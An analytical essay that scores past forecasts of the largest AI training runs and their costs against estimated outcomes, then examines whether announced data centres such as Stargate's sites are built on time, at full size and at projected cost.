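Forecasts of the largest training run are easier to score than claims about a bubble because they usually include a number and a year. The outcomes, however, are themselves estimates. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 (March 2023), 5.0 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra (December 2023), 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 3 (February 2025) and about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 (July 2025). GPT-6 Astra now has the highest estimate, at 9.4 × 10^26. These figures are uncertain by a factor of at least 3 either way, so if a forecast differs from one by 0.5 orders of magnitude, the error may be in the estimate rather than the forecast.

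Costs are harder still to estimate. The costliest known run of 2024 was GPT-4.5's, which probably lasted from May to September. Epoch AI gives 80% ranges of 40,000–100,000 H100s, 90–165 days and $1.50–3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the (geometric) middle of each range gives:

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

If the three uncertainties are independent, the 80% range for the cost is about $205 million to $750 million.

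### OpenAI's 2018 trend

In its 2018 post "AI and Compute", OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Compute had therefore grown almost 12-fold a year and 300,000-fold in total. (The version that AI Impacts quotes gives a doubling time of 3.5 months.)

Growth in training compute then slowed to about a third of that rate. Epoch AI found that compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year after 2018 among models that ranked in the top ten for compute at release. Restarting OpenAI's line from GPT-3 in May 2020 removes any earlier error, but the line still projects 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP for March 2023, 13 times GPT-4's compute. For September 2026, it projects about 1,600 times GPT-6 Astra's compute.

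Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that early researchers could scale up quickly because their experiments were far smaller than their hardware allowed, but that beyond about 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. OpenAI's chart also ended with AlphaGo Zero, a game-playing system that used most of its compute to simulate games. Including such outliers makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards.

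### $1 billion or $35 million

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast that the most expensive training run would reach $1 billion by 2025. Two years later, experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier questions) answered a similar question about 2024 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The superforecasters' median forecast was $35 million. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compared the two forecasts and found that the tournament's was already too low in 2023.

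Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Cotra's forecast was therefore too high by a factor of about two, and the superforecasters' forecast was too low by a factor of about eleven, using the GPT-4.5 estimate.

Cotra had asked how much a company would spend on a model that could transform the economy, and what share of that would go on the final training run. Many of the tournament's forecasters instead estimated the current cost and multiplied it by a modest factor. Those who argued for low figures said that costs had been stable at around $10 million for years and that cheaper chips would offset larger models. The experts began with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters, then lowered them after discussion, moving further from the outcome.

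Extrapolating the trend would have been more accurate, even starting from that $10 million. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* measured growth of 0.49 orders of magnitude a year up to July 2022, which turns $10 million in October 2022 into about $120 million by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' longer-term forecasts implied that spending would double only every 8.4 years and reach about $300 million in 2050, a level Grok 4 passed in 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that individual forecasters did not beat simple trend extrapolation across the tournament's 38 resolved questions, which covered subjects from hydrogen prices to AI.

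The superforecasters didn't know that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, in the middle of the tournament. OpenAI didn't release it until March 2023.

Secrecy also affects Cotra's score. Cotra expected the costliest run to be an unreleased one, costing 2 to 8 times as much as the costliest released model. If such a run existed in 2025, it cost $1–4 billion, and the $1 billion forecast was accurate or too low. (In 2022 Cotra had become less confident that a $1 billion run would happen by 2025, which looks right if there was no such run.)

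Cotra's spending forecast was one input to a model of when transformative AI would arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges the model's forecasts of spending and chip prices to be close, but its forecast of algorithmic progress to be far too low, at 30% a year when the actual rate was about 200%. The model also left out longer training runs, which Epoch AI says account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Because of these two errors, the model had effective compute growing 3.6 times a year instead of 10.7. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230.

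### Forecasters on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus has asked several times about the compute used in the largest training run. Its question *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) first resolved at 13,500 petaFLOPS-days, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, against a median forecast of about 1.5 × 10^24. The next outcome was 2.7 × 10^24. Both outcomes are well below GPT-4's training compute, so they probably cover 2021 and 2022. If the second covers the period to the end of 2022, it is too low by a factor of about eight, because GPT-4 had already finished training by then.

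Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data*, a February 2023 report, gives forecasts from nearly 20 professionals, recruited from the top 2% of the site's forecasters, and from a public tournament. The professionals' median forecast for the largest training run was 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2023 and 2.9 × 10^25 in 2025. The public's forecasts were about twice as high. A month after the report, OpenAI released GPT-4, which had used three times the compute the professionals forecast for 2023 and over 70% of their forecast for 2025.

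Forecasters did better once they knew about GPT-4. Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* opened in June 2023. The first of its four dates to resolve, and so probably 2023, had a median forecast of $128 million and an outcome of $178 million. The median for the next date, probably 2024, was $379 million, close to the central estimate of GPT-4.5's training cost.

### Amodei's $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion

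In 2024 Dario Amodei said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year, and up to $10 billion within two years. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya has said that Amodei forecast roughly $100 billion by about 2027.

The 2024 forecast was about 2.5 times too high if GPT-4.5 was the costliest run, though the top of that model's cost range comes close to it. GPT-6 Astra would have cost about $940 million at Grok 4's price per FLOP, and probably less on newer chips, so the $10 billion forecast for 2026 was about ten times too high. OpenAI has committed to spend roughly $50 billion on all its compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and a $100 billion run in 2027 would cost twice that.

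Amodei may have meant the cost of the whole cluster rather than the training run's share of it. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, the Abilene site cost about $31 billion, so his $10 billion forecast for 2026 would be about a third of the actual figure. The forecast scores −0.5 on this reading and +1.0 if he meant the run's share.

### An audit of *Situational Awareness*

In June 2025, a year after Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an auditor checked its numbers against public data. For training compute, the auditor started a line at GPT-4 and raised it by half an order of magnitude a year:

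FLOP = 2.1 × 10^25 × 10^(0.5 × years since March 2023)

Grok 3 was about 0.4 orders of magnitude above this line. Other recent models were 0.2 to 0.5 below it, including Claude Opus 4 at 0.24 below. Part of that shortfall may be measurement error. Epoch AI's list gave GPT-4.5 only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 0.5 below the line, but Epoch AI says it has better evidence about that model's cluster and training time. At 15–35% utilisation, 63,000 H100s running for 122 days supply 1.0–2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, between 0.3 below the line and 0.1 above it.

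The auditor judged total investment to be in line with the forecast. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned about $320 billion of capital spending for 2025, against a forecast of $300 billion, though not all of the planned spending was for AI. The auditor also judged chip output to be in line, at an estimated 12–16 million accelerators against a forecast of 15–20 million. That judgement was generous, because AI's share of TSMC's most advanced production was 6–7%, against a forecast in the mid-teens. The auditor's figure for electricity, 2.3–2.9% of the US supply against a forecast of 3%, included power that companies had contracted for but were not yet using.

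The largest clusters shown to have run a single job had 100,000–150,000 GPUs, while the line required 300,000. The auditor put the gap at 0.17 to 0.5 orders of magnitude, but the lower figure should be 0.3, because 150,000 is half of 300,000. A gap of 0.17 would require a cluster of about 200,000 GPUs.

AI revenue lagged behind Aschenbrenner's forecast. He expected a leading company's AI revenue to reach $10 billion a year by early 2025. Microsoft's whole AI business passed that in January, but OpenAI reached it only in June, and no company had reported anything near the $20–40 billion he expected by December.

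The auditor also estimated gains of 0.55 orders of magnitude a year from better algorithms and 0.56 from unhobbling, while Aschenbrenner had forecast about 0.5 for each. The auditor's estimates combine results from separate papers, and their ranges (0.2–0.8 and 0.2–0.9) are so wide that they are a weak test of the forecast.

The weakest step concerns Llama 4 Behemoth, a Meta model that was still in training. Epoch AI multiplied its 288 billion active parameters by 30 trillion tokens and the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token to get 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 0.76 orders of magnitude below the line. The auditor argued that updating the parameters, passing data between chips and other overheads multiply this by 2 to 6, which raised the estimate to 1–3 × 10^26 FLOP and put the top of the range on the line.

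Most of those overheads add time but little arithmetic. Passing data between chips takes hardly any operations. Updating a parameter takes perhaps a few dozen, while processing a batch of several million tokens takes tens of millions for each active parameter. Attention, which relates tokens to one another, does add arithmetic, but normally far too little to double the total. The auditor had left faster attention code and 8-bit arithmetic out of the algorithmic gains because they save time without reducing the number of operations, and the same rule excludes these overheads.

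The adjustment also treats Behemoth differently from GPT-4, the starting point of the line. If GPT-4's figure rises by the same factor, the gap stays at 0.76. In any case, the forecast was about the largest training runs, and Grok 3 was already above the line.

### The same forecasts in late 2026

Aschenbrenner's forecast line reaches 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra is 0.1 orders of magnitude below it. Grok 3 was well above the line 19 months earlier, but the line has since risen sixfold while the record for training compute has doubled.

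Epoch AI's faster growth rate, the baseline of 4 to 5 times a year that it recommended in 2024, is further from the outcome. Starting from Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it gives 2.3–4.2 × 10^27 FLOP for September 2026, which is 0.4 to 0.6 orders of magnitude too high. But in its study of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI counted fourfold annual growth from 2024. Starting from the study's publication date, August 2024, gives about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, which is almost exactly right. The starting date affects the forecast as much as the choice between fourfold and fivefold growth does.

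Aschenbrenner expected $500 billion of AI investment in 2026, and analysts now expect the same four companies alone to spend over $720 billion that year. He also forecast "tens of millions" of accelerators, which is too vague to score closely. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. The compute in all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, faster than the yearly doubling Aschenbrenner assumed for compute investment.

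The forecast of a million-H100 cluster in 2026 was right for sites, since Abilene is about that size, but too high for single training runs. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs. If each equals 2.5 H100s, 100,000 of them equal 250,000 H100s, a quarter of the forecast (0.6 orders of magnitude below it).

### Who was too high and who was too low

A positive error in the table means that the forecast was too high.

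| Forecaster, year | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Error (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trend, 2018 | Largest run, March 2023 | 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^25 | +1.1 |
| Cotra, 2020 | Costliest run, 2025 | $1 billion | $500 million | +0.3 |
| Metaculus, from 2021 | Largest run, probably 2021 | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^24 | +0.1 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Costliest run, 2024 | $35 million | $390 million | −1.0 |
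| Metaculus professionals, 2023 | Largest run, 2023 | 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.0 × 10^25 | −0.9 |
| Metaculus professionals, 2023 | Largest run, 2025 | 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 | −1.2 |
| Metaculus public, 2023 | Largest run, 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 | −0.9 |
| Metaculus, from mid-2023 | Costliest run, probably 2023 | $128 million | $178 million | −0.1 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Largest run, September 2026 | 2.3–4.2 × 10^27 FLOP | 9.4 × 10^26 | +0.4 to +0.6 |
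| Amodei, 2024 | Costliest run, 2024 | $1 billion | $390 million | +0.4 |
| Amodei, 2024 | Costliest run, 2026 | Up to $10 billion | About $1 billion | +1.0 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Largest run, February 2025 | 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^26 | −0.4 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Largest run, September 2026 | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP | 9.4 × 10^26 | +0.1 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Largest site, 2026 | 1 million H100-equivalents | At least 1.02 million | 0.0 |
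| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI investment, 2026 | $500 billion | Over $720 billion | −0.2 |

Skilled general forecasters working before GPT-4's release made all the large underestimates. They knew less than people inside the AI companies, and they expected growth to slow soon. The large overestimates came from extrapolating a period of unusually fast growth and from an executive's view of what companies would be willing to spend. Forecasts based on growth of 3 to 5 times a year have stayed within about 0.6 orders of magnitude of the outcomes, though they cover less than three years.

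Amodei's figures were too high partly because companies found a way to improve their models that took less compute. Until September 2024, most language models used about 100 times more compute for pre-training, the initial phase of learning from text, than for the training that follows it. New methods for training models to reason then let developers match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. Each GPT generation had used about 100 times the compute of the one before, and Transformer reports that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern. But OpenAI made GPT-5 smaller than GPT-4.5, and reached nearly 10^27 FLOP with GPT-6 Astra 13 months later.

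OpenAI's total computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, but a forecaster who knew this in advance would still have been wrong about the size of GPT-5. Total compute is steadier than the compute used for a single model because it combines many decisions, most of which companies make years ahead. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a change in its plans for one model hardly affected the world total.

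Totals are not necessarily easier to predict accurately. Aschenbrenner expected investment to double each year, so an error of 0.16 orders of magnitude equals about six months of expected growth. His error of 0.1 for the largest run equals between two and three months, because he expected training compute to grow faster. But his forecast for the largest run was about nine months behind events when Grok 3 came out, so its accuracy in September 2026 is partly luck. The size of one named company's next model is the hardest of these quantities to predict.

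### What disclosure would settle

Developers could settle most of the disputed figures by publishing a few numbers for each model. Outsiders can calculate pre-training compute from the active parameters and training tokens, but developers would also need to publish the compute used in later training. To calculate the cost, outsiders need the number and type of chips, the length of the run and the price per chip-hour. The utilisation rate and arithmetic precision would let them check the compute figure against the chip-hours.

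Few developers publish even the total compute used to train a model. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP describes only one estimate, Inflection-2's, as directly reported. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* separates figures that developers reported from those that Epoch AI inferred from hardware, cost or test scores. When Epoch AI used test scores to estimate the compute of models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It doesn't use that method for reasoning models, whose scores also depend on how long they run when answering.

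The cost of training GPT-4.5 is still in dispute. Epoch AI's article on GPT-5 uses $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training in a worked example, but a footnote puts the cost slightly below Grok 4's $500 million. With the actual number of chips, days of training and hourly price per chip, one could calculate the cost and replace both estimates.

Even a ratio between two models' training compute can help check an estimate. Inflection said that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10^24, less than the 1.0 × 10^25 reported for the weaker Inflection-2. If Inflection-2.5 used at least as much compute as Inflection-2, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 20% more than Epoch AI's estimate.

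Legal thresholds are too coarse for checking forecasts of training compute. The EU AI Act places requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 103–306 models will exceed that by the end of 2028. GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra are both above the threshold, although GPT-6 Astra used about 45 times as much compute.

Developers would also have to agree on what counts as training compute. A company can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. Checking Cotra's forecast would instead require each company to disclose the size and cost of its largest training run of the year, whether or not it released the model.

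## Whether announced data centres are built on time and at full size

Outsiders can check a data centre more easily than a training run, because satellites photograph the site every few days and builders must file for permits. Stargate is the best-documented large case, with a public target, named sites and nearly two years of records.

### Stargate from January 2025 to December 2026

In January 2025 the Stargate partners said they would begin investing $100 billion immediately. Six months later their joint venture had reportedly not completed a deal for any site, though Oracle's project in Abilene, Texas, was well advanced. On 23 September OpenAI (2025) announced five more US sites, which brought planned capacity to nearly 7 GW, including Abilene and projects with CoreWeave. The first of Abilene's eight buildings became fully operational at about the same time, 16 months after workers began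 clearing the land.

In March 2026 OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW and said it would put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took the adjacent 900 MW with Crusoe, the site's developer.

Epoch AI's survey *OpenAI Stargate* (17 April 2026) found work under way at seven US sites with a combined planned capacity of over 9 GW. Only Abilene was operating. The sizes below are facility power.

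| Site | Planned GW | Work began | Expected completion | Later news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Q2 2024 | Q4 2026 | Probably complete in November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 | Gas plant permit in November 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 | Gas pipeline delayed |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 | First building due October 2026 |
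| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Q1 2026 | Q4 2028 | |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 | |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Q4 2025 | Unknown | |

The survey first put Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 GW, with completion expected in the third quarter. Six days later, Epoch AI cut the figure to 0.3 GW and moved completion to the fourth quarter, because Oracle had just posted that 200 MW was running there. Two more buildings had looked finished in satellite images from March, but those images don't show whether the chips inside are working.

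Lordstown is a weak entry on the list because it is mainly a factory for servers and data-centre equipment. Epoch AI saw cleared land there but no large-scale data-centre construction. OpenAI had said that Lordstown and Milam County could reach a combined 1.5 GW by 2027, but Epoch AI doesn't expect Milam County to be complete until the end of 2028.

At the end of April, OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already passed its goal of "securing" 10 GW by 2029. "Securing" means signing contracts, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). OpenAI had signed 3 GW of this in the previous 90 days, including 2 GW from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. In August, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a second, much larger Ohio campus,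 with at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure. The campus's first 800 MW of computing capacity is due in 2028, and construction will run through 2032, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026).

Oracle said on 10 September that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, with 618 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two were operating by 1 November, bringing the total to 824 MW. Oracle gave no date for those two, and the estimate assumes they took as long as an earlier building. Abilene appears to be the only one of the seven sites in operation. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists one Stargate site as newly operational in the month to 5 December, with 200 MW in the United Arab Emirates.

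### Five forecasts of a gigawatt

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five US sites would pass 1 GW of facility power. All five were already under construction, and the forecast dates were only two to eight months away. The forecasts can be roughly scored against Epoch AI's later records, after converting the IT power in those records to facility power.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Reached 1 GW | Delay |
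|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Fayetteville (Microsoft) | March 2026 | Not by late November | Over 8 months |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | Not by late November | Over 6 months |
| Abilene (Oracle) | July 2026 | About 1 November | 3–4 months |

All five sites were completed later than forecast, with a median delay of about four months. If each site had been equally likely to be early or late, the chance of all five being late would have been 1 in 32, so the forecasts were probably too optimistic. Outsiders made these forecasts from photographs and permits, but companies' own targets are usually no more cautious.

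The delays at Fayetteville and Prometheus are the least certain. At Epoch AI's usual conversion ratio for hyperscalers, the two sites now have about 0.76 and 0.81 GW of facility power. Since Epoch AI's estimates can easily be off by a factor of 1.4, either site could have passed a gigawatt already. Epoch AI also called Fayetteville a borderline case from the start, so it may be smaller than expected rather than delayed.

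The same records give build times, which Epoch AI measures from the first visible land clearing or construction until there is evidence of 1 GW. Colossus 2 took 15 to 16 months, New Carlisle about 25 and Abilene about 29. Even Colossus 2, the fastest of the three, took over three months longer than the 12 months xAI had projected.

### Surveys of the wider market

The data firm Sightline Climate found that up to 11 GW of the data-centre capacity due worldwide in 2026 had been announced but showed no sign of construction, while another 5 GW was under construction, according to its report covered in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Sightline warned that up to half of the projects due in 2026 could be delayed, and found that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 had run late. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) attributes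 the same 11 and 5 GW figures to another firm, Currence, but they match too closely to treat the two as independent counts.

Sightline's figures are hard to reconcile. Projects typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so if work on 11 of the 16 GW hadn't begun, 69% of the capacity would not open in 2026, well above the "up to half" in the warning. Sightline also expected 2026 to beat the 2025 record of nearly 6 GW, which would be impossible if only the 5 GW under construction opened. The most likely explanation is that the database misses some construction.

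SynMax, which sells construction forecasts based on weekly satellite images, estimated with the Financial Times that about 40% of projects due in 2026 were at risk of slipping by more than three months. SynMax's check of its own record, *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?*, covers 168 projects, totalling 11 GW, that as of September 2025 were due to open by the end of June 2026. Half of that capacity, 5.5 GW, opened on time.

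SynMax had forecast an earliest, a median and a latest opening date for each project. For 12 projects, the reported opening date was earlier than SynMax thought physically possible, and 11 of them slipped, by an average of 282 days. Among the 100 projects whose reported date fell before SynMax's median, 69% of the capacity slipped. Assuming that every project would be late would have been right for 50% of capacity overall, so SynMax's forecasts were a modest improvement.

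SynMax reports outcomes only for the projects it had warned about, not for the 68 it had no reason to doubt, but subtraction gives a rough figure for those. Of the 5.5 GW that slipped, 5.2 GW was in the group with warnings, so only about 0.3 GW of the remaining 3.5 GW was late. If these figures are right, the images help to tell late projects from punctual ones.

These figures come from SynMax, which sells the data, and they cover only one starting date, which SynMax chose. SynMax doesn't report how far its median dates were from the actual opening dates, or how often projects opened between its earliest and latest dates. The check therefore supports using SynMax's data to spot implausible schedules, but not to predict the month a data centre will open.

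A forecast of total capacity can be close even when many individual projects are late. SynMax reports that about 10 GW came online across the market by June 2026. Adding up the projects on the September list would have given a forecast of 11 GW, about 10% too high. Half of the listed capacity was late, but projects that weren't on the list supplied 5.3 GW. The delays and the omissions were both large errors that roughly cancelled out, and they may not do so again.

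### Projects that moved fast

Some large projects have opened very quickly. At xAI's first Memphis site, mobile generators arrived in June 2024 and the first cluster was running by September, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy and data-centre projects. Colossus 2 had 239 MW of IT power in October 2025, less than eight months after land clearing began, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Its owner, now called SpaceXAI, described a further expansion of over 400 MW in a stock-market filing, and Epoch AI estimates that the company finished it on time in June 2026. Colossus 2 is now the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks, at 1,246 MW.

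Amazon also built the first seven of 30 planned buildings at its New Carlisle site quickly, though sources differ on how long they took. Construction began in September 2024 and the seven were running within seven months, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025). Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the first land clearing to February 2024 and the seven buildings' opening to June 2025, 16 months later. DataCenterNews called the campus "fully operational" in October 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that 18 buildings were operating by October 2026 and expects the rest in 2028.

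Both builders had power early. Sightline found that developers who signed power and equipment contracts in good time were bringing capacity online fast. Not every developer can copy xAI, which, according to Cleanview, rented about 1,140 MW of turbines from a single supplier, two-thirds of that supplier's order book.

Planned sizes have grown as well as shrunk. In late November 2026 Epoch AI raised its projection for Meta's Hyperion site from 1,632 to 2,064 MW, and in early December it more than doubled its projection for a Google site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa.

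### Why sites run late

Power is the most common problem. Utilities can take years to connect a large site, so at least three of the seven Stargate sites are using on-site gas plants. Patrizio reports that sites with their own generation make up fewer than 10% of those announced but nearly half the capacity. A developer that builds its own power plant avoids the wait for a grid connection but needs turbines or fuel cells, a gas supply and an air permit, any of which can be late.

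The New Mexico site, also called Project Jupiter, will run on gas-powered fuel cells, so it needs a pipeline. The state twice refused the proposed route, and the pipeline was delayed to February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*). In September 2026 Oracle, the main tenant, sent the developer a force majeure notice, which invokes a contract clause that excuses a party from obligations it can't meet because of events outside its control. Oracle wants to delay its payments if the site misses its 2028 date (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*).

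Oracle says the project is on schedule, and six weeks after the notice Epoch AI still projected completion in 2028. The notice is weak evidence of an actual delay, because sending one costs little compared with paying rent on an empty building. But it does show that the tenant, which knows the project well, thinks a delay is likely enough to prepare for.

A state can stop several projects at once by pausing permits. Texas paused approvals of gas plants for data centres for two months in autumn 2026. When it resumed in November, it approved about 5 GW in a week, including a 2.6 GW plant for the Stargate campus in Shackelford County. That campus needs more than twice the power its earlier permit covered. The state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised to pause data-centre permits after taking office in January, but says she can't stop sites that already have them. In *Texas Clears the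 Way*, Thomas (2026) expects the state to approve up to 8 GW more before she takes office.

Local opposition is the main cause of outright cancellation among those that have been counted. The research firm Relae found that such opposition stopped 16 US projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, *Data center cancellations double*, 2026). Relae values the 16 projects at $64 billion. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports at least 75 projects and $130 billion for the first quarter, but it counts delayed projects along with blocked ones.

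Sixteen cancellations would be about 2% of the 777 large projects that Currence tracks, though the two databases may not cover the same sites. At that rate, roughly 8% of projects would be cancelled each year. The rate is rising and could rise further. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November on a campaign that backed curbs on data-centre construction, as Deutscher (2026) notes in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*.

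Shortages of grid equipment, such as transformers, and of skilled workers come up in most accounts of delay, but nobody seems to have measured how many months of delay each one causes. At Abilene, the 1 GW substation was still unfinished in January 2026, when buildings 3 and 4 were nearly ready, so the substation may have delayed them. Labour will matter more as sites get larger. OpenAI, for example, expects its new Ohio campus to create 35,000 construction jobs.

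Financing has so far caused less delay than one might expect. Oracle, which will own the chips at five of the seven Stargate sites, spent $28.5 billion on capital projects in its latest reported quarter and had negative free cash flow of $5 billion. On 20 November it said it was fully funded to deliver its OpenAI contract through new share and bond sales and planned vendor financing, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026).

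### Late, smaller, moved or cancelled

An announced data centre can open late at full size, open on time but smaller, or never open. Its capacity can also move to another place or another customer. News reports often call all of these "delays" or "setbacks", but they have different effects on how much compute exists and who has it.

OpenAI cancelled its part of the Abilene expansion, which cut its own plan for the site by 0.9 GW. If Microsoft builds the adjacent 0.9 GW, Abilene will still reach about 2.1 GW and total compute will be the same. If OpenAI finds the capacity elsewhere, it will only be delayed, though the delay may be long. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI paused a project in the UK because of high energy costs and dropped a site in Norway. It is too early to classify the UK project as a delay or a cancellation.

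Progress towards Stargate's 10 GW goal varies just as much with the definition.

| What counts as progress | GW | Share of 10 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts signed, April 2026 | Over 10 | Over 100% |
| Planned size of the seven sites, April 2026 | Over 9 | Over 90% |
| Estimated to be operating at those sites, November 2026 | 1.2 | 12% |
| Oracle's confirmed deliveries, September 2026 | 0.9 | 9% |

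The figures for operating capacity leave out cloud capacity that OpenAI rents from companies such as CoreWeave. OpenAI's wider definition of Stargate includes this rented capacity, so the share would be higher on that definition, but OpenAI hasn't published the figure.

Builders never planned to open the capacity at an even pace, so having 12 per cent open after nearly half of the four years does not by itself show that the programme is behind. Epoch AI expects five of the seven sites, totalling 8.1 GW, to be complete in the fourth quarter of 2028, which leaves no slack. If those sites slip by four months, as the typical site did in Epoch AI's 2025 forecasts, the programme will miss its deadline but still deliver almost all the promised capacity by spring 2029.

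### A fair test

A fair test needs a list of sites, with their planned sizes and completion dates, fixed in advance. For Stargate, the April 2026 survey could provide this list. The judge should then record the capacity operating at each site on 31 December 2028 and again on 31 December 2029, to distinguish a short delay from both on-time completion and failure. Capacity that OpenAI has moved to a new site should count towards the company's total but not towards the original site. The judge should also check satellite estimates against chip counts or statements from the tenant, because an error of a factor of 1.4 could make a finished site look 30% too small.

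Uptime Institute expects a quarter of proposed capacity to be built, which would give about 2.3 GW across the seven sites combined. Ansar, Lezak and Wolf estimate that 38–70% of expected capacity arrived in 2024, and the same share here would give 3.5 to 6.5 GW. Uptime's discount is probably too severe for these sites, because it applies to proposals and construction has already started. Less than 3.5 GW operating at the end of 2029 would mean that the sceptics were right even about projects under construction, while more than 8 GW would mean that Stargate was at worst somewhat late.

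In November 2026 SpaceX, which now owns xAI's data centres, raised its estimate of the capacity it will build in 2027 from 10 GW to about 13 GW. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, call this possible and say they have identified over 9 GW of it, with 3.6 GW under construction. At the pace of Colossus 2, the fastest gigawatt site so far, a site had to start by mid-September 2026 to reach a gigawatt by the end of 2027. Since most of the 13 GW is not yet under construction, SpaceX would have to build it faster than that or build many smaller sites at once, each closer in size to the 239 MW that xAI opened in under eight months.

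## Whether data centres cost what was projected

At Epoch AI's costs per gigawatt, the 13 GW that SpaceX hopes to build in 2027 would cost about $390 billion if the company is counting facility power and $490 billion if it means IT power. Comparing a projection with an actual cost can therefore suggest a large overrun where there was none, or hide a real one, if the two figures define power differently.

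### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power consists of $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. Bernstein Research estimated a similar total of about $35 billion in October 2025, with 39% going on GPUs (Techflie, 2025). The other shares below come from *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, which also covers Bernstein's analysis.

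| Component | Share of cost | Cost per GW |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 39% | $13.7 billion |
| Generators and turbines | 6% | $2.1 billion |
| Transformers | 5% | $1.8 billion |
| Backup power supplies | 4% | $1.4 billion |
| Cooling | 4% | $1.4 billion |
| Networking, other server parts, building and the rest | 42% | $14.7 billion |

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, prices a 200 MW campus at $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt. He assumes that GPU systems, at $40 million per megawatt, take up only 70% of the capacity. If they took up all of it, the campus would cost $53 billion per gigawatt at the same prices. Newer chips also raise the cost. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* uses Nvidia's Vera Rubin, the generation after the Blackwell chips in Bernstein's estimate.

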